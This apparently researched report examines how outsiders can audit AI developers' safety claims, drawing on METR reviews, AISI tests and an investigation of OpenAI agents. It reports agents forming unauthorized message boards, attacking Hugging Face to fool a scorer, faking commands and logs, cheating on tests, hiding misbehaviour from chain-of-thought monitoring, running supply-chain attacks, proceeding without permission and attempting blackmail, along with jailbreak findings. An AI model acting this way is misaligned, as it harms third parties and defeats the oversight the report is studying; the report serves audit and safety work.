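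In another document, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the test was fair. An outsider can try to jailbreak the public version of Astra, but can't repeat the comparison without OpenAI's set of requests.

The reader also has to trust OpenAI's choice of requests. It is sensible for OpenAI to retest its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, but a model may do better against familiar attacks than new ones. To judge the 91.5%, an auditor would want to know how many of the requests used methods that appeared in Astra's training.

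Even if 91.5% is a fair figure, it doesn't show how well Astra resists a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. So a reader can't work out the success rate of a real attack from the refusal rate, and it could be higher or lower than in this example. STREAM's questions about how a developer ran and scored its tests would be useful here, although STREAM was written for biology and chemistry.

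Sometimes a developer discloses enough for a reader to question one of its other claims. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the difference could have come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI says that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions in its alignment tests overall, which supports the explanation that Astra misbehaved less. An auditor could check by having people review a sample of the unflagged tasks, judging the model by its actions instead of its stated reasoning.

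### Why developers leave things out

Developers give security, misuse and trade secrets as their main reasons for withholding information. Security is a good reason not to publish the details of how a company guards its model weights or monitors its own staff. The risk of misuse justifies withholding a working jailbreak, or a biology test whose questions and answers would teach someone how to make a weapon. Keeping ordinary test questions private is also practical, because future models might learn the answers in training.

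Trade secrets are harder to assess because the safety and commercial reasons for withholding them can overlap. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

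McCandlish's argument is plausible. If a training method doubled the speed of research, publishing it could speed up every other developer. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for any given deletion.

None of the three reasons explains the most common omissions in the Audit Cards study. A thief or a rival would gain very little from learning who paid the testers, how many days they had, whether the safeguards were on or whether the developer could edit the findings. For Opus 5.5, METR published its payment terms, its days of access and Anthropic's right to edit. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed gave other explanations, including lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show how good a test was. The extra work of fuller reporting could burden small testing firms.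 A developer might also leave out the conditions of a test because they make the result look weak, and readers usually can't rule that out.

A developer with a good reason to withhold something can still disclose that it has done so. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to say that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used that right and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae notes, but they know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

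Auditors can also share the full report with a limited group instead of publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the complete report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted METR report, which would let people Anthropic did not choose see the evidence.

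## Reviews based on internal records and interviews

A few outside reviewers have seen evidence that developers keep out of their public reports. METR has done most of these reviews, so what the public knows about them comes largely from one organization working under terms that companies would accept.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on its planned redactions.

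METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its threshold for autonomy. METR couldn't search Anthropic's systems itself, so it read what Anthropic provided and then asked questions.

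Many of the questions were in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not directly penalized the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. A model penalized this way might stop mentioning its misbehaviour but continue it.

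Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who accepted the completed checklist without asking for details would have relied on a mistake.

METR also wanted to put the same questions to employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account didn't differ substantially from the checklist.

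METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but couldn't directly verify them. The estimates helped to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap. METR also had only Anthropic's word that nobody had reported a breach of the company's policy related to sabotage.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had improved the report in the meantime. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, so readers can see only the questions.

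### The reports on Claude Opus 4.6

A reviewer who suggests corrections and then endorses the corrected report is partly assessing their own work, and readers never see how weak the original was. In 2026, METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version.

METR (2026) received a draft of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. It had the unredacted text and asked for more information on over two dozen points. Some of Anthropic's private answers settled METR's objections. For example, METR asked whether the model mentioned cheating in its reasoning when it cheated on impossible tasks, and Anthropic said that it generally did.

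Other answers gave METR new reasons for doubt. Anthropic said that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those. It also said that a test of the model's ability to carry out a secret side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

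METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Even with private access, METR relied partly on publicly observable evidence, and it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

It did so more heavily in its next review, which examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

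Details in the system card already showed that this was oversimplified. Three employees had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible, and Anthropic had then messaged all five to clarify what they meant. The card didn't mention that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which Anthropic disclosed to METR in correspondence. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no.

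METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems in the questionnaire. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result if every employee had put the chance at 40%. A heading described the capabilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. Messaging only the people who gave alarming answers could have had the same effect. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. An auditor would want to read the messages or talk to the five people.

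METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic didn't veto either review, although both were critical. METR reworded one minor point in the first review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and made no redactions in the second. METR wants later agreements to drop the veto.

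### OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, so anyone can download the model and train it further. Before the release, OpenAI ran such training itself to test whether a malicious user could raise the model to the High threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI says this work takes a lot of resources, so it asked outsiders to critique its method rather than repeat the training.

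METR was one of the reviewers of OpenAI's research (METR, 2025). Over what OpenAI describes as several weeks, METR read an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of tests, and met the researchers. The transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had gone through the same treatment. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk, concerned better or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

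METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered because it was the only one of four on which OpenAI's o3 model had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. A review of methods can produce improvements like this. METR confirmed most of the changes by reading OpenAI's published paper, which is weaker than checking the underlying records.

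OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR's table has eight, possibly because METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly met. METR had asked what result would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process", and when METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. In the model card, OpenAI writes that the default model doesn't reach its "indicative thresholds" for High. An auditor couldn't confirm that from METR's review, because METR didn't know what the thresholds were.

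OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. It asked for one material cut, a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says the cut didn't change its conclusions. However, the comparison was about the thresholds, so readers lost some evidence on the point METR thought OpenAI hadn't resolved.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

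The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full inquiry into an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits.

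On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The transcripts included the agents' full chains of thought. The investigators also received the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators later took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

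OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set. Financial auditors use a similar check to find bills missing from a client's books. Without the test, the investigators could have described the incident from less than a third of the evidence without knowing how much was missing.

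| What the report relies on | How far the investigators checked it |
|---|---|
| The transcripts cover nearly all the agents on the board | They traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set |
| Their reconstructed times for the agents' actions are about right | OpenAI supplied 20 exact times, and the estimates were within a few minutes |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI attested to this, and they noticed no sign of redaction |
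| The main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same system | OpenAI estimated this, and they didn't investigate it carefully |
| The main model involved was for research and not intended for release | OpenAI stated this, and they had no access to the model |

The public learned facts from the records that no system card could have contained. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. Their chains of thought show that they knew the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for agents that tried to alert a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

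At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked, and the investigators discovered this only on their third visit. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors normally trust a system log more than a manager's account, but that is unsafe if the log records an AI agent that has learned to alter it.

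The investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading, because no human could have read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The model made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

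OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

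Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Any reviewer who needs the company's permission to return will feel similar pressure.

### What an internal auditor could add

Developers already review some of their own work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a review of the 2025 sabotage report that criticized its argument, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on decisions, examined the gpt-oss tests. Neither team's work is quite internal audit, which would check whether staff had followed the rules.

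An internal auditor has advantages that METR lacked. They work at the company all year, know which system holds which record, and can have logs preserved before someone deletes them. They can also read trade secrets without months of negotiation. When OpenAI's staff repeated the tracing exercise on the Hugging Face messages, they started from 2,000 messages, whereas the investigators had started from 100. An outside auditor could use such work after redoing a sample of it, which would take far less effort than starting from nothing.

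A company pays its internal auditor, can narrow the audit's scope and can keep the findings to itself. Having the auditor report to the board helps if executives made the decisions under review, though the board also wants the company to do well. Internal reviewers may also miss the same problems as their colleagues. Anthropic reviewed its February risk report internally, but a miscounted survey answer was still in the report when METR finished its original review in April.

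Outside auditors should ask for every internal audit report from the period under review, along with management's responses. If an internal auditor found in March that staff had skipped a test, and the company claimed in June that it had run every test, the outside auditor would have a specific contradiction to resolve.

### What staff can say, and why they may not

Interviews can explain what people wrote in internal records. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth and helped them understand how OpenAI had put the data together. Several also said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, well before the period the investigation covered. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other so readily.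 The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

These researchers were helpful, but an auditor can't assume that others will be. An employee who talks frankly may lose money or a career. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars, unless they agreed not to criticize the company. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, which relays reporting by Vox and Bloomberg, adds that Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would.

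Staff may also hold back because they think unwelcome findings will not be acted on. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left because the company had become guarded about publishing bad news on AI and jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was turning into a propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI could talk about hard subjects but should also build solutions. The account relies largely on anonymous sources, and because it concerns economic research, it is only indirect evidence about what safety staff would tell an auditor.

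Staff who volunteer for interviews may be those with the fewest complaints or the most. An auditor would learn more by choosing names at random from a full staff list, keeping those names from managers, and asking about specific events that can be checked against the records.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

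Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid.

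OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organizations, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

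*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, a critic of OpenAI, reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers. Those commentators hadn't seen the investigation either, so their belief isn't evidence about what happened. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules on confidential information, and a developer that couldn't prevent leaks would have good reason to refuse auditors access. But a company could also use those rules as a pretext to get rid of critics, and its promise of privacy to former employees would conceal that too.

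OpenAI holds all the records that could settle the matter. An auditor would need the policy in force at the time, the findings of the investigation, the researchers' messages to METR, and any instructions about what Korbak could share. Knowing whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way for the same conduct would also help. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the messages contained secrets that Korbak had no permission to send, while his would be much stronger if they contained only what his job required.

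Employees don't know the answer either, and that affects interviews whichever side is right. Someone who believes a colleague lost his job for talking to METR will be careful with the next evaluator, so an auditor may hear no complaints because staff are afraid to make them. Written rules on what staff can tell an auditor would help, as would a promise from the developer to notify the auditor before dismissing anyone who had assisted the audit.

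### Embedded evaluators

The visits to OpenAI in July and August began after the damage had occurred. An embedded evaluator would work inside a company for longer and could observe decisions as the company made them, which is closer to what Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-3. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already moved somewhat in this direction for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

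In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and on 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow. According to KJZZ, the evaluators' job is to assess both the safety of AI systems and the practices of the companies that develop them.

METR's October study of Anthropic used the company's internal data and came after the pledge. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers worried that the company would retreat from its promise, and Korbak feared in particular that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, was "actively finalizing contracts" with them and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express.

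Embedded evaluators can differ in how independent they are. One could have to ask the company for each document, as METR did, while another could have access to the records and choose what to open. The contract should state whether the company can veto a report or only redact it, and whether it can end the arrangement when the findings are unwelcome. It should also specify what staff may tell the evaluator without asking permission, since the dispute over Korbak's dismissal is partly about that.

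## New tests of models and safeguards

An auditor with access to every record at a company could find out what its staff had tested, how, and with what results. But some commitments are about how a model or safeguard behaves today, and an auditor can check those only by running a new test or finding someone else who has.

The clearest example of a commitment that needs new tests is a promise that filters will block dangerous requests. Logs from several months ago may show that the filters worked then, but the developer may have changed them since, and attackers have had time to look for ways around them.

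A claim that a model is below a capability threshold is harder to check, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't give the model enough help. In 2026 AISI found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. An auditor can learn from the records how hard the developer's testers tried. If they didn't try hard enough, someone has to rerun the test to see what more effort would have produced.

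The same is true of a claim that others can reproduce a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written by the developers' industry association, explains that outside testers seldom repeat everything and usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. By following the written procedure, they may find a mistake in the original test or discover that the score depends on small changes in the wording of the prompts. Even when both tests are run honestly, the scores will rarely match exactly, because a model's answers vary at random. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between 43% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would count as a contradiction.

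### What each kind of access allows

Any customer has black-box access, which is enough to attack a public safeguard or rerun a benchmark. But the tester often can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter stopped it. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Developers sometimes switch filters off for testers so they can test the model alone.

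METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an example of grey-box access. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). A tester who can read the chain of thought may find a plan to cheat or a remark that the task might be a test. The tester still relies on the company's answers to the questionnaire, and can read only the reasoning that the model wrote down.

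A tester with white-box access can also examine the model's internal activity and train it further. A little training may bring out an ability that no prompt does. In October 2026 AISI reported on biological models with public weights, whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material. It found that the filtering worked, but that further training might undo it. Testers couldn't have learned this by prompting alone. They don't need permission to do such work on public weights, but for a closed model the developer has to let them use the weights, its most valuable asset.

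### Government tests of recent models

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, it also found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. These findings help to interpret claims such as OpenAI's description of its safeguards as "our most robust yet" in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That could be true even if an expert could get past the safeguards in an afternoon. An auditor would learn more by asking how many hours skilled attackers needed and comparing that with the figure for the previous model.

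AISI's test results for GPT-6 Astra were less favorable than OpenAI's. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" in a new set of alignment tests. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

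Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI used a range of tests, while AISI put the model in a situation where breaking the rules could help it succeed. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol. In tests that the outside firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in which models attack real software and hardware, and Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Astra could therefore have completed more unauthorized attacks than Sol partly because more of its attempts worked. An auditor would want to know how often each model tried. Still, if a developer promises that a model will stay in scope, a completed unauthorized attack breaks that promise whether it resulted from greater willingness or greater skill.

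In outside tests, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and carried on without getting it. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out but its system card described them. An auditor who read the whole card would have known to ask the testers for more detail.

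### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment and safety tests on each other's public models. Both used an API, and each relaxed some of its external filters for the other. They published their results on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude played users and invented situations, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude then scored the tested model's behavior. Each main score is an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 conversations of 80 turns.

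Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful plans, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Anthropic tested only the models, not the further safeguards in OpenAI's products.

In a second test, Anthropic had an automated investigator look for bad behaviour without a list of scenarios, 50 times for each model, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Someone who had seen only one of the two tests would have been too confident about how o3 compared with Claude.

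OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. On tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Which behavior is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user compared with no answer.

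In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 versions each, the Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader, which had marked some safe answers as harmful, especially when a model steered the user elsewhere instead of refusing bluntly. OpenAI also found that the Claude models had resisted some requests in less common languages apparently because they didn't understand them, so this protection could disappear as the models get better at languages.

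Each company knew its own models best, and this affected the tests. OpenAI's staff developed some attacks on OpenAI's own models and replayed them unchanged on Claude, so Claude may have looked stronger than it was. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it put tool instructions into the text of the conversation, as it did for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's normal mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues don't think this changed the findings on misuse or sycophancy, but it made their more complicated tests of deception hard to interpret, and they published no numbers for those.

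A rival has the expertise and computing power that many independent testers lack. It also has a commercial reason to be harsh, and a reason to be lenient if the other company is testing its models at the same time. Both companies published the methods and faults, which lets readers partly judge whether the testing was fair. The findings also aged quickly. By the time they came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither company had included in the tests.

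### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. An auditor tries 1,000 requests and the safeguard blocks them all. This doesn't prove the claim, because if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the auditor would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

To find out how many trials are enough, let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual standard is 95% confidence, so the auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

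(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When the failure rate *p* is small, the chance of *n* clean trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*). Setting this to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3, gives *np* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 300, the limit is about 1%, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean trials. If the safeguard fails once during testing, the auditor needs about 4,700 trials to support that same 1 in 1,000 limit.

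The trials also have to be independent. OpenAI's jailbreak test had about 1,200 prompts, but they were variations on 60 questions. Suppose a model had passed all of them. If every prompt counted as a separate trial, the limit would be 0.25%. If the model tended to pass or fail all versions of a question together, the test would amount to only 60 trials and the limit would be about 5%.

Testers also have to score the answers. At ten minutes per trial, a person would need 500 hours to score 3,000 trials, so testers generally use an automatic grader. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, 3,000 trials in which it finds none support an upper limit of about 1 in 800 on the rate of harmful answers.

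Even a perfect test of this kind only estimates how often the safeguard fails on requests like those in the sample. That may be what an auditor needs to know about accidents, where users aren't trying to cause a failure. The estimate is much less useful for deliberate misuse, because attackers try requests, notice which ones nearly work and revise them, rather than choosing requests at random.

If a filter fails on one phrasing in every 10,000, the developer's claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 is true, and an auditor who tries 3,000 random phrasings has a 74% chance of finding no failures. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can share it with others and keep using it, and the filter will then fail every time.

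Attackers may also find a jailbreak quickly. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So for a claim about misuse, an auditor should hire skilled attackers and report their experience, time, tools and budget along with what they found. If they find nothing in 40 hours, the auditor can say that this team failed in 40 hours, but can't calculate from that how likely the next team is to fail.

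### Tests that give the wrong answer

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring decision. METR gives a model coding tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a task takes a person. Here METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

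Sol often cheated. In some tasks it exploited the testing software to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
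|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

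METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An auditor who cited METR as independent support would be relying partly on the company's own numbers. OpenAI also made a stronger claim than METR supported when it wrote in the system card that Sol doesn't reach its High threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than Critical.

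More than one tester has found models cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought, so testers can't rely on either to detect it. According to The Decoder, the rates in AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. Nobody had told the models to cheat. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these results don't show that it cheats more than Sol. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can also influence how often a model cheats.

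The questions can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that many developers have used to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. As Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The other 362 problems probably contain a smaller share of faults, because models failed them less often. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a good model's score and familiar problems raise it, and the total doesn't show how far the two effects cancel out.

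An auditor who reran SWE-bench Verified might get the same score as the developer and repeat both errors. Somebody has to read the problems and the answers to find them, as OpenAI did. The Frontier Model Forum calls this methodology review and treats it as a separate kind of work, in which outsiders ask whether a test measures what the developer says it measures.

### Models that recognize a test

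Companies test models to predict how they will behave in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it detects the test. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of awareness limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off, and took some precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

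Tests could make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use. A model might behave well because it detects a test, then behave worse with real users. An artificial scenario can also provoke behaviour that would hardly ever occur in real life, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of samples. This is good evidence that o3 could choose blackmail, but it doesn't mean that 9% of real companies using o3 should have expected it.

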